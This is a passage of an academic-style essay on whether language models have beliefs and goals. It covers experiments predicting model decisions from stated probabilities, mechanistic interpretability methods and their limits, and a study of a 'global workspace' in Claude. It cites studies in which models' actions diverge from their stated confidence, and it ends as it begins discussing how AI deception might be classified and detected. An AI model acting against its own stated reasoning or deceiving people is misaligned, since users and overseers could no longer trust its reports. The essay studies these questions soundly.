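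The formula also worked for kinds of question that Smolin and Wilder hadn't used to fit it. They fitted it to two of the three ways of telling the model when to act and predicted decisions of the third kind, then did the same with two of the three domains and the remaining one. For the most capable models, the predictions remained very accurate even when both the kind of question and the domain were new, but for weaker models they got much worse. Smolin and Wilder still had to estimate the belief about each new case from other answers about that case, so only the relation between believing and acting carried over from kidney patients to werewolves. That relation is what everyday psychology is supposed to describe.

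We may need fewer than 16 questions to find out what a strong model believes. For the best models, predictions from one stated probability achieved over 90 per cent of the improvement over chance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together. Stated probabilities were much less informative about the weaker models.

Weaker models also responded differently to equivalent questions. They often needed to be surer that a patient was ill to bet on it than to screen him under an equivalent rule. A person who dislikes gambling might do the same, and Smolin and Wilder don't call it irrational. They suggest that even these models have degrees of belief, but don't turn them into numbers consistently.

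These results are good evidence that ascribing degrees of belief to strong models helps us predict their answers, but it is less clear that they are evidence of belief. A hospital's risk calculator might work out a patient's risk from his age and blood pressure and compare it with whatever threshold the question implies. A single number would predict its decisions perfectly, but few people would say that the calculator believes the patient is ill. The language models made judgements about kidneys, werewolves and surveys from written descriptions, which no such calculator can do. But the experiment didn't test whether a model's estimate was connected to its other beliefs, for example by telling it that the clinic had mixed up two patients' records. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. That denial is harder for an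 interpretationist to defend.

### Why other studies found incoherence

In several other studies, language models look much less coherent. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, measured how confident seven models were about future events and then asked them to bet on those events at prediction-market odds. The models bet on the side their confidence favoured at most 79 per cent of the time, and strong models such as GPT-4o often did so less than half the time. They could follow the instructions, since six of the seven always chose the right side when the bet was on a fair coin and the market odds were wrong.

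Some of these bets may reflect a mistake about betting rather than the lack of a belief. Suppose the market puts the chance of an event at 30 per cent and the model puts it at 40. The model should bet that the event will happen, because the bet costs less than the model thinks it is worth. If it bets only on what it thinks is more likely than not, it will bet against the event, and Pal and his co-authors will count it as inconsistent. Smolin and Wilder's main analysis would fit a higher threshold to that question and predict the bet correctly. The coin toss wouldn't have revealed this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

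This can't explain the other two experiments, which only required models to behave differently when they were less confident. In one, models could look up the answer to a trivia question if they were unsure. In the other, a user told them that their answer was wrong. Most models searched more often when their confidence was low, and were more likely to give up answers they had been less confident in, but both relationships were fairly weak.

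*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar failure. The models' stated confidence was often a useful guide to whether they were right, but they kept answering questions even when the penalty for a wrong answer was so high that they would have done better not to answer. The models may be able to estimate how likely they are to be wrong but fail to use that estimate when deciding whether to answer.

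In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues, including Wilder (2026), tested whether the probability a model states reflects all the relevant information it uses. If it does, then among patients to whom the model gives a 20 per cent chance of heart disease, those it diagnoses as ill should have the disease no more often than the others. If they have it more often, the model's decisions are using information that its stated probability leaves out.

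All 16 combinations of model and medical dataset failed this test, but the strong models' stated probabilities were only slightly incomplete. Taking the decision into account as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5 or 6 per cent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model.

Other studies compare a model's probabilities with each other instead of with its decisions. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found human-like errors in these probabilities, similar to those in GPT-4's estimates. For example, a model might put the chance that a patient smokes at 30 per cent, and his chance of having a disease at 40 per cent if he smokes and 10 per cent if he doesn't. His overall chance of disease should then be 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19 per cent. If the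 model puts it at 25 per cent, its probabilities are incoherent, but it could still base every decision about him on 25 per cent. Yamin and colleagues found that models whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities didn't necessarily do well on tests of coherence. Newer models still have this problem, and in *Latent Coherence* (2026), coherence varied about 4.5-fold between seven frontier models.

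Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, tried several ways of getting models to update on new evidence. Some methods produced almost exactly the change that probability theory requires, while others produced something more like a rule of thumb. Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often did better on the tasks. The researchers infer that the models' assumptions about the world were wrong, in which case calculating correctly from them can make the results worse.

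The results conflict partly because the studies tested different models. Pal and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are older than GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study. But more capable models aren't always more consistent. The correlation between consistency and task performance averaged 0.51 across Pal's experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models.

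The tasks probably matter at least as much. Smolin and Wilder told models to reason before every answer, so a strong model could write down an estimate and compare it with the threshold in the question. Pal and colleagues took some of their measures of confidence from a one-letter answer, without reasoning. When they asked models to state their confidence after answering, the models became more consistent about when to back down. It would help to repeat the betting and search experiments with the strongest models and let them reason first. If those models still bet against their own estimates, Smolin and Wilder's results would apply to a narrower range of behaviour than they seem to.

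### Whose belief is it?

When we say that GPT-5.6 Terra believes a patient is ill, it isn't obvious what has the belief. The same weights may be in use in thousands of conversations at once, and the model may reach different conclusions in some of them than in others. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the model, a particular set of weights, from an instance, the model together with the text it is working from.

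They compared the two by having Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain. Each model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, without having to give a probability. Smolin and Wilder then gave each piece back to the model five times and asked for a probability each time. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model started from. This would happen, for instance, if the average answer typically varied by ten percentage points between pieces of reasoning, and the five answers based on the same piece also typically varied by ten.

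So instances of one model can disagree because they have reasoned differently about the same facts. But the disagreement could still be small, even if it makes up half of the variation, because the answers to a case might all be close together. One instance's answers also usually helped to predict another's decision about the same case, though the second instance's own answers predicted it better. It therefore seems reasonable to ascribe to the model a belief that nearly all its instances share, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and to ascribe a judgement about a particular patient to the instance that made it.

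*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) provides similar evidence. When researchers elicited a model's beliefs in separate conversations, its probabilities often broke basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 100 per cent. Within one conversation, the stronger models were mostly coherent. This might be because each conversation has its own set of beliefs, but a model can also see its earlier answers in a conversation and make the next one fit.

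Even a single instance may take a while to settle on an action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents reasoned about which of four actions to take, and the action an agent was most likely to choose changed six times on average before it committed to one. The right intention to ascribe to such an agent would therefore depend on how far it had got in its reasoning.

Philosophers have also tried to decide which of these things, if any, could be a mind. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) prefer the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs on a single conversation, whatever hardware it uses. They argue against choosing a piece of hardware, since one conversation can move from a server in New York to one in Texas, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. David Chalmers prefers a "thread", which can continue even if the provider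 switches to a different model partway through the conversation.

Jonathan Birch rejects both proposals. He thinks little besides the transcript connects one step of a conversation with the next, too little for anything to persist through it. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model carries forward much more than the words, because as it processes each token it stores lists of numbers that later steps can use. In one fairly small model, Llama 3 70B, the step at the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens.

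This is a good reply if Birch's complaint is that the steps are too loosely connected. But the same model can recompute all these numbers from the transcript. Smolin and Wilder's experiment relied on something like this recomputation, because they fed the same reasoning back to the model several times and treated the answers as coming from one instance. The results show that beliefs depend on the text as well as the weights, but they don't show whether a single thing holds those beliefs throughout a conversation.

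Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the possibility that a model, or an instance of one, has a mind only while it adopts a particular persona. Smolin and Wilder's method could help assess this possibility too, by measuring how well a model's answers in one role predict its answers in another.

### Measuring goals as well as beliefs

We learn much less from Smolin and Wilder's experiment about what models want. In 12 of the 13 decisions, the question specifies which outcomes to prefer, so the model only has to follow instructions. The exception is the plain question of whether to screen the patient. If a model starts to say yes when its belief that the patient has the condition reaches 8 per cent, it is acting as if missing a case were 11.5 times as bad as screening a healthy person (0.92 ÷ 0.08). But we can work this out only because the model's stated probabilities show how strong its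 beliefs are. Without them, we would face Chisholm's circle again, because we couldn't tell whether a model that recommended a lot of screening was pessimistic about patients' health or especially keen not to miss anyone.

This matters for claims that a model is deceiving someone, which usually depend on what it intends as well as what it believes.

An agent may do badly at a goal because it isn't able to do better, so comparing what it does with the best way of achieving the goal isn't enough to measure how strongly it pursues that goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate ability from willingness. It first uses smaller tasks to find out what a model can do, then tests how fully the model uses those abilities in a larger task. For example, a model may be able to get an accurate estimate by measuring something many times, but measure it only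 once when the larger task depends on it. A weak model that uses all its abilities might therefore count as more goal-directed than a strong one that stops early.

This measure complements Smolin and Wilder's because it covers gathering information and carrying out plans, which take more than one decision. It doesn't show what a model would pursue if nobody gave it a task. It also depends on the smaller tasks being a fair test of ability. A model might measure accurately and add correctly but lose track when it has to do both, and we could mistake this for a lack of willingness.

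Long tasks may also make beliefs harder to ascribe. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models at first revised their beliefs about a game roughly as probability theory requires, but did so less well as the game went on. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, several frontier models started out overconfident about succeeding at a task and became more so as they worked through it. A model might therefore pass Smolin and Wilder's test on every separate question and still be hard to predict after several hours of work. Smolin and Wilder say they have tested only single decisions.

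The 16 answers also don't show how a model arrives at them. Two models could give the same answers about every patient but work them out differently, like the networks that learned the Clock and Pizza algorithms. Smolin and Wilder think the two kinds of research can help each other, because researchers can use a precise account of what a model does to decide what to look for inside it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two to study goals. It compares an agent's actions with the best possible ones, tests whether the agent still pursues the same goal when the environment changes, and uses probes to study what its internal states represent.

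## Can an opaque network's workings be described without psychological terms?

Smolin and Wilder could predict a model's decisions without knowing how it reached them. To find out how, researchers have to look inside, which is in some ways much easier with a neural network than with a brain. They can read every weight and activation exactly, change any of them while the network is running, and repeat an experiment with identical results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. But researchers usually don't know how a model performs a given task, because nobody planned how it should.

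This opacity is different from secrecy, because a company's own engineers can read all of a model's weights and still not know how it distinguishes a joke from an insult.

### Why the design stance fails

A player who takes the design stance predicts a chess computer's moves from its program, but nobody has a program of that kind for a language model. Knowing what the developers decided, such as the number of layers and the arithmetic each unit performs, is enough to predict roughly how long the model will take to reply, but not whether it will say Canberra or Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia.

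She also has nothing to compare the model with when it makes a mistake. If a pocket calculator displays 13 for 7 + 5, an engineer can look for the component that doesn't match the circuit diagram. When GPT-4 miscounted letters, its multiplications were presumably correct, and no diagram showed which of its weights should have been different.

Something like the physical stance works for an opaque network, but it isn't much use. Someone could do the network's arithmetic by hand and correctly predict its reply, but this would explain only one reply at a time.

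This leaves her with two options. She can take the intentional stance and ask what a helpful, well-informed assistant would say. This takes a second and often gives the right answer. Or she can try to reverse-engineer the network, which means working out a design that nobody drew up and treating it like an engineer's plan. Reverse engineering could fail even with perfect measurements, because the network's methods might be too complicated for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite assumption, that people can understand the algorithms networks use to deal with new cases, the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism". They describe it as a conjecture and think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if it is true.

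### Features, circuits and interventions

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers usually start by looking for features, which are roughly the things a network encodes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports that early work on image classifiers suggested that single units respond to things like red or a vertical edge. In larger networks, single units often don't match single features, so researchers look for features in combinations of units instead.

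Suppose a layer has only two units, with activations of 3 and 4. We can draw these as an arrow on graph paper, three squares across and four up. To measure how far the arrow goes in some direction, we take an arrow of length 1 in that direction, multiply the two arrows' matching numbers and add the results. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), this gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, and for (0.8, −0.6), 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. If the measurement along the first direction is high when the text is about Paris and low otherwise, researchers would call that direction a feature for Paris, even if neither unit tracks Paris by itself.

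On a flat sheet, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, so a layer with two units can keep only two features completely separate. A layer with thousands of units can hold far more features than it has units if their directions only need to be *almost* at right angles. Many researchers think language models store features this way, which they call superposition. The features interfere with each other slightly, but this does little harm if only a few are active at once.

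A list of active features doesn't explain how the network gets from one to the next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that many behaviours depend on components in several layers working together, and researchers call these connected components a circuit. In a network that recognises rectangles, for example, some units might detect edges, others might combine edges into right angles, and a final unit might respond only when there are four right angles.

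Researchers test their account of what a circuit does by intervening on it. Suppose a model is given "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" and predicts "Juana". The researchers then run the model on a version in which Juana gives the mango away, and copy one component's activations from that run into the original run. If the model now predicts "Kristi", that component carries information about who gave the mango to whom. Researchers can also delete a component's contribution, or strengthen a feature by adding more of its direction to the activations.

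### A direction and what it is about

Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use "feature" both for the direction and for what the direction is about. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. The two are easier to confuse in a "Paris feature" than in the word "Paris", which has five letters and names a city of two million people. One question about the vehicle is whether a model uses a single unit or a combination of units for Paris, and one about the content is whether the model has information about the city or only about which words tend to occur near its name.

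We could try to explain what the network does by describing only the vehicles. Certain strings of tokens increase activation along the direction, which we can call D. The weights in the next layer then increase activation along another direction, E, which makes the token "France" more likely. This mechanistic explanation uses no psychological terms, and an engineer could use it to predict what would happen if she deleted D.

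But this explanation leaves out what the strings that increase D have in common. They might include "the French capital", "where the Louvre is" and the Polish name "Paryż". Without mentioning Paris, we could only list them, as with Fodor's many forms of payment. The explanation also leaves out why the answer is correct. One of the networks that learned to add on a clock face takes the midpoint between two points and finds the nearest line. Until we know that the points stand for 7 and 9 and the line for 4, we can't explain why this is a good way to add.

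Someone who wants to avoid psychological terms could say that D just detects text about Paris, as a smoke alarm detects smoke. That may be all there is to content in simple cases, but we still have to decide what D detects. If D also increases when the text is about Paris Hilton, perhaps it detects the name rather than the city. Williams and colleagues mention several things that could determine a representation's content, including its causes and the behaviour it leads to. Philosophers haven't agreed on an answer.

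So we can describe how a network produces its output without mentioning content, but we usually have to mention it to explain why the network is good at a task. Explanations that mention content are psychological in the sense used here, though they needn't be intentional, since a model can represent something without believing it.

### Does the network add *x* and *y* first?

To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers first have to define what following an algorithm means. Many use causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal definition. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can translate the network's states into the algorithm's states so that changes to the two have matching effects. Changing the network and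 then translating the result should give the same state as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and we think it computes *x* + *y* first. We guess that certain units in the middle of the network hold this sum. We run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations of those units. Then we run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace those units' activations with the recorded ones. If we are right, the network will use 4 + 5 = 9 instead of 1 + 2 = 3, and its output will be 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

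An output of 12 does not show which pair of numbers the units have summed. If the units held *y* + *z*, the network would add 11 to 1, which is also 12. All three possible pairs give the same result, because each number in (4, 5, 6) is three more than the matching number in (1, 2, 3). We can distinguish the pairs by copying the activations from a less regular input, such as (10, 20, 60).

| What the units hold | Output for (1, 2, 3) after copying from (4, 5, 6) | Output for (1, 2, 3) after copying from (10, 20, 60) |
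|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 9 + 3 = 12 | 30 + 3 = 33 |
| *y* + *z* | 11 + 1 = 12 | 80 + 1 = 81 |
| *x* + *z* | 10 + 2 = 12 | 70 + 2 = 72 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 15 | 90 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Researchers run many swaps like this and calculate how often the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. They call this proportion interchange intervention accuracy.

In a real network, the sum may be spread over many units that also hold other information, so researchers need a map that picks out the part of the activations to swap. They usually train this map until the swaps produce the predicted outputs, then test it on new inputs. Most researchers allow only linear maps, and so assume that the network stores the sum along certain directions.

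### Too many explanations pass

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map, and there is growing evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues therefore allowed any map at all, and proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network that performs a task perfectly can be mapped onto any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, and that the network could still produce any output from every layer. Under these assumptions, a network that computes *x* + *y* + *z* by adding *x* and *y* first also counts as adding *y* and *z* first.

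The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a map in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find some. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on sentences like the one about the mango. In the algorithm they looked for, one inner variable records whether the first or the second person is giving something away, and the answer is the other person. With a sufficiently complex map, accuracy was 100 per cent even for untrained models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. With a linear map, accuracy came close to 100 per cent only once the model had finished training.

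These results are less strange given how much a complex map can compute. A network with random weights scrambles the sentence but doesn't destroy the information in it. The map can unscramble that information, compute who gave the mango to whom, and set activations that make the network produce the right name, in which case the map has done the task and the network has only carried the information.

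The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that if we can match physical states to computational states however we like, any ordinary object carries out any finite computation. A common reply was that a real computer would also have responded correctly to inputs it didn't receive. Interchange interventions test something like this, because they check what the network would do if its inner states were different. Sutter and colleagues showed that even passing this test isn't enough to establish which computation a network carries out, unless we limit how its states can be matched to computational states.

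Limiting the map doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to act like a landing light with two switches, which is on if exactly one switch is up. The network could compute this in more than one way. For instance, it could check that at least one switch is up and that they aren't both up, or check for each of the two ways in which only one is up.

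The network had only two inner layers of three units each, so Méloux and colleagues could examine every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly by themselves. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logical steps like "at least one is up", and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started with algorithms and looked for them in the network. They tested only two, and found 159 places where one or the other fitted perfectly.

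So many explanations may fit the network because it has only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise. But when Méloux and colleagues widened the inner layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. The researchers couldn't examine every circuit in a larger network that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, but they found 3,209 circuits that worked in its last few layers alone. They accept that language models might not have the same problem, but think that anyone who believes this needs to show why.

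Some of these explanations are compatible. If either engine of a plane can keep it in the air on its own, "the left engine keeps it flying" and "the right engine keeps it flying" are both incomplete, and a better explanation mentions both engines. Some of the 85 circuits may be related in this way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and suggests that more targeted interventions can help resolve it. But the hundreds of interpretations of a single circuit assign different roles to the same units, so they can't all be combined in this way.

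The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard methods, they found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to match the people's emotions. They had run a huge number of tests without correcting for how many they ran. If we test a thousand unrelated things and accept any result that would occur by chance 5 per cent of the time, we should expect about 50 false discoveries.

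To produce a similar result in a neural network, the researchers gave random weights to BERT, an older language model, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Many activation patterns seemed to match whether a review was positive or negative, and a probe could predict this better than chance. A standard correction for multiple tests removes most of the false matches, but it doesn't account for the probe's success. Even a random network turns "wonderful" and "terrible" into different numbers, so a probe can learn to tell them apart although the network has learned nothing about reviews.

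Researchers can check for this by running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and seeing how much better the trained network does. Neuroscientists can't make a copy of a brain with its connections scrambled. This check would catch an error like the salmon result, but it wouldn't help us choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network and not the random one.

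### Is there one correct explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that researchers should look for a particular explanation that the network already contains. They define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that are "model-level" (about the trained network itself), "ontic" (referring to things that really exist in it), "causal-mechanistic" (describing how one step causes the next) and "falsifiable". They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, but explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer.

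This definition excludes many explanations that only predict what a network does. Saying that an assistant wants to be helpful might let us predict its replies accurately, but it wouldn't count as an explanation unless we could find the steps in the network. But the definition doesn't exclude psychological terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves describe networks as performing computations over representations, which have content.

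They also argue that there is only one explanation for others to be faithful to. The landing-light network is a problem for this view because all the interpretations of a given circuit fit the same activations, so we can't tell which is correct by checking them against the activations. They could answer that only the activations and the arithmetic are the real explanation, and that the interpretations summarize it more or less well. But we already had that explanation before we started interpreting the network.

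Williams and colleagues doubt that researchers should expect to find one true way to divide a network into parts. One of their examples is the sparse autoencoder, an extra network trained to redescribe activations as a few active features from a long list. When researchers make the list longer, a single feature often splits into several more specific ones, and they often treat this as a sign that the method hasn't yet found the real features. Williams and colleagues compare the splitting to biology, where researchers don't have to choose between studying organs and studying cells. The best division depends on the goal, such as controlling a model's outputs or understanding how it deals with new cases.

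This seems right about features that differ only in how specific they are, because a feature for cities and a feature for French cities can both be real. It helps less with explanations that contradict each other. If one researcher says that a network adds *x* and *y* first and another says that it adds *y* and *z* first, they make different predictions about what changing the inner sum would do, and having different purposes wouldn't make them both right.

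### What helps researchers choose

Researchers don't normally compare thousands of explanations, because they begin with a guess about what the network is doing. They would look for *x* + *y* in a network only if they already thought that it adds. Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test, so researchers think of a few and look for those. The mechanism they find therefore depends partly on the higher-level hypothesis they started with.

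A network's behaviour can help researchers choose a hypothesis. Williams and colleagues think researchers in this field underestimate its value, and recommend studying unusual cases and the ways a model's performance breaks down. For example, if a network makes mistakes whenever *x* + *y* is more than 100, whatever *z* is, that suggests it computes *x* + *y* first. Researchers could then look for this sum inside the network, using maps too simple to do the addition themselves. An explanation that passes both kinds of test is much more credible than one that only fits the activations.

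So in practice the evidence for a mechanism isn't separate from evidence about higher levels. This fits the new mechanists' view that psychologists' functional analyses are sketches of mechanisms. But the higher-level hypothesis doesn't have to be psychological, and in this case it comes from arithmetic. For many other things that language models do, such as following an argument or planning a rhyme, there is no theory as good as arithmetic, and the existing theories are mostly about people.

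### A workspace in Claude

According to global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel without our being aware of them. We become conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared "workspace" that makes it available to all of them. We can then talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something similar in Claude, mainly in Sonnet 4.5. They took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

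They started with the information that the model could put into words. For each layer, they calculated how much a small change in each activation would change the final layer's activations, for the current token and later ones, and took the average over a thousand prompts:

*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>.

Here *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the list of activations at layer ℓ, and *h*<sub>final</sub> is the list at the final layer, from which the model calculates a score for each token. By combining *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> with this score calculation, the researchers got a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Increasing the activations in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point. They call combinations of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space.

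The researchers had chosen these directions for their effect on the model's output, so it isn't surprising that changing them changes its reports. They also tested whether the directions have the other functions of a workspace described in the theory. In one test, the model was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The "spider" direction was active in the middle layers, though the word wasn't in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this gave the predicted answer in 70 per cent of 50 prompts for Sonnet 4.5, and 54 per cent for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

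The researchers also tested whether different processes use the same direction. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Of 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 gave the predicted answer, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

Other tasks didn't depend on these directions. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it went on writing in fluent Spanish.

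The J-space also has a much larger effect than its size suggests. The researchers isolated the part of the model's representation of a concept that lies in the J-space, which made up only about 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. When they prompted the model to think of a sport, for example, and swapped this part for the matching part of another sport's representation, the new sport became one of the model's top five answers 59 per cent of the time. Swapping the rest of the representation, adjusted to the same strength, did this only 5 per cent of the time.

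### The structure and its name

We could report these results without the word "workspace" by saying that a small set of directions, each of which makes a particular word more likely, has a large effect on some tasks and very little on others. It is harder to say which tasks these are without using psychological words. Gurnee and colleagues say the J-space matters for reporting and flexible reasoning but not for "automatic" tasks, such as continuing a text or recalling a simple fact.

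The researchers also suggest that we could define a model's automatic tasks as those that don't depend on the J-space. But then their independence from the J-space would be true by definition, and we would have learned nothing about either. To test whether automatic tasks depend on the J-space, we need another way to decide which tasks are automatic, such as whether people can do them without paying attention. The researchers admit that this criterion matches their results only partly.

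Psychological terms can also make a result sound stronger than it is. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently but did worse at more complex internal reasoning, according to the paper. In a summary for general readers, however, Anthropic wrote that Claude had "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

Anthropic also published invited comments from other researchers as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Patrick Butlin and three co-authors separate three claims that "workspace" could suggest. The weakest is that the model can report and reason with some of its representations but not others. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what effects its contents have. The strongest is that the stream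 is a workspace as global workspace theory describes it, connecting specialised modules and sending the same information to all of them.

Butlin and his co-authors think there is strong evidence for the weakest claim and some evidence for a unified stream. They point out that directions chosen for their influence on future words would probably have large effects inside the model even if they had little else in common. The J-space is also unlikely to match any real workspace exactly, because it contains a direction for each token. A concept like "sheepdog" may not have a token, while "dog" and "DOG" may have one each.

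The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, are more enthusiastic, but they list several differences between language models and the brain. The brain's workspace depends on signals that loop, whereas a language model processes each token in a single pass through its layers. In people, information also enters the workspace either suddenly and completely or not at all. Later analyses by Anthropic found something like this in Claude when the evidence was ambiguous, though Dehaene and Naccache don't think the question is settled.

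Even if "workspace" turns out to be the wrong word, the theory has been useful because it led to experiments that researchers probably wouldn't have thought of by looking at the directions alone. For example, people seem to need consciousness to learn that one thing predicts another when there is a gap between them. So Anthropic's researchers showed Claude sequences of words in which the first word determined the last, such as "violin" and "river", with other words in between. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when there was no gap.

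The success of such predictions is evidence that the model and the brain have something in common, but each further similarity that the word "workspace" brings to mind needs its own test. The comparison could also lead researchers to test only what the theory suggests and miss mechanisms that have no counterpart in people.

### Explanations for the people affected

Most people who want a network's decision explained don't want to hear about directions or circuits. The philosopher John Zerilli argued in 2022 that they shouldn't have to, and that we can explain the decision by treating the network as an agent that acts for reasons. When a bank manager refuses someone a loan, we expect reasons that the applicant can follow and dispute, and we don't ask what happened in the manager's brain. Critics complain that many explanations of networks' decisions are easy to understand but leave out most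 of how the network works, and sometimes misdescribe it. Zerilli thinks that putting understanding first is still broadly the right approach.

This is a reasonable account of what the applicant needs, provided that the reasons she is given are the ones that produced the decision. Suppose the bank says that its network refused her because her income was too low, but the decision depended on her postcode. People in poorer areas tend to have lower incomes, so the bank's explanation would fit most of the network's decisions. It would still mislead the applicant, who might spend a year trying to earn more. The bank could discover the mistake without looking inside the network, by changing the income on her application and leaving the postcode as it was.

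Zerilli could accept all this, since we can also test a bank manager's stated reasons in this way, and they are sometimes wrong too. But the bank's engineers may need a different explanation. If they want to stop the network from using postcodes without retraining it from scratch, they have to find out where and how it uses them, and "it thought her income was too low" won't help them do that.

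## Which psychological words require evidence from inside the system?

The bank could check its explanation without looking inside the network, but we can't check every psychological claim that way. If a man says he does jigsaw puzzles by picturing where the pieces go, we learn very little about whether that is true from watching him finish one, because he might have done it some other way.

### Deep and shallow concepts

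In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin distinguishes "deep" psychological concepts, which apply only to systems that work in a particular way, from "shallow" ones, which apply to anything with the right abilities and behaviour, almost regardless of the mechanism.

Mental imagery is his main example of a deep concept. By some estimates, about 4 per cent of people have aphantasia, meaning they report little or no mental imagery. Psychologists often study imagery by showing people two drawings and asking whether they show the same object from different angles. Most people say they work out the answer by rotating one of the objects in their minds. People with aphantasia can also do the task, more slowly than others but more accurately. We conclude that they manage without imagery, rather than that they have an unusual kind of it, and there is some evidence that they make less use of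 the brain's visual networks. For the same reason, solving every rotation problem wouldn't show that a language model pictured anything.

Nausea is also deep, because the word refers to a sensation with a specific basis in the body, and a machine that merely avoided bad food wouldn't have it. Boredom seems shallower, since we might describe it as getting less new information than one wants. Shevlin puts belief and desire at the shallow end.

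One objection is that the distinction is only about words. In English, aeroplanes fly but submarines don't swim, and this makes no difference to the study of fluids. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that whether computers can think was no more interesting than whether submarines can swim. Shevlin largely agrees, but points out that someone who asks whether her AI companion understands her may not be satisfied with a technical report on its architecture. We can also use the distinction to work out what could prove an ascription wrong. For example, a brain scan could help to show that someone wasn't using imagery, but nothing about a submarine's engine could show that it isn't travelling underwater.

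Interpretationists treat belief as shallow, but Fodor does not. To support the shallow view, Shevlin imagines that we meet aliens with an industrial civilisation but nothing like our emotions, hunger or pain. We could hardly make sense of what they did without ascribing beliefs and desires to them.

This shows that we would use the word "belief" before we knew anything about the aliens' insides, but it leaves open whether something inside them could make us take it back. Many of us would take it back if each alien turned out to work like Block's machine. So "belief" may be compatible with a great many mechanisms, but not all of them.

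### Three ways to mislead

It is harder to say whether "deception" requires evidence from inside the system, because people use the word for very different things. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts a classification of animal deception that Robert Mitchell and Nicholas Thompson introduced in 1986.

A stick insect looks like a twig, so birds leave it alone. This is passive deception, because the insect does nothing to produce the resemblance and can't stop it. It would look just as much like a twig in an empty glass tank.

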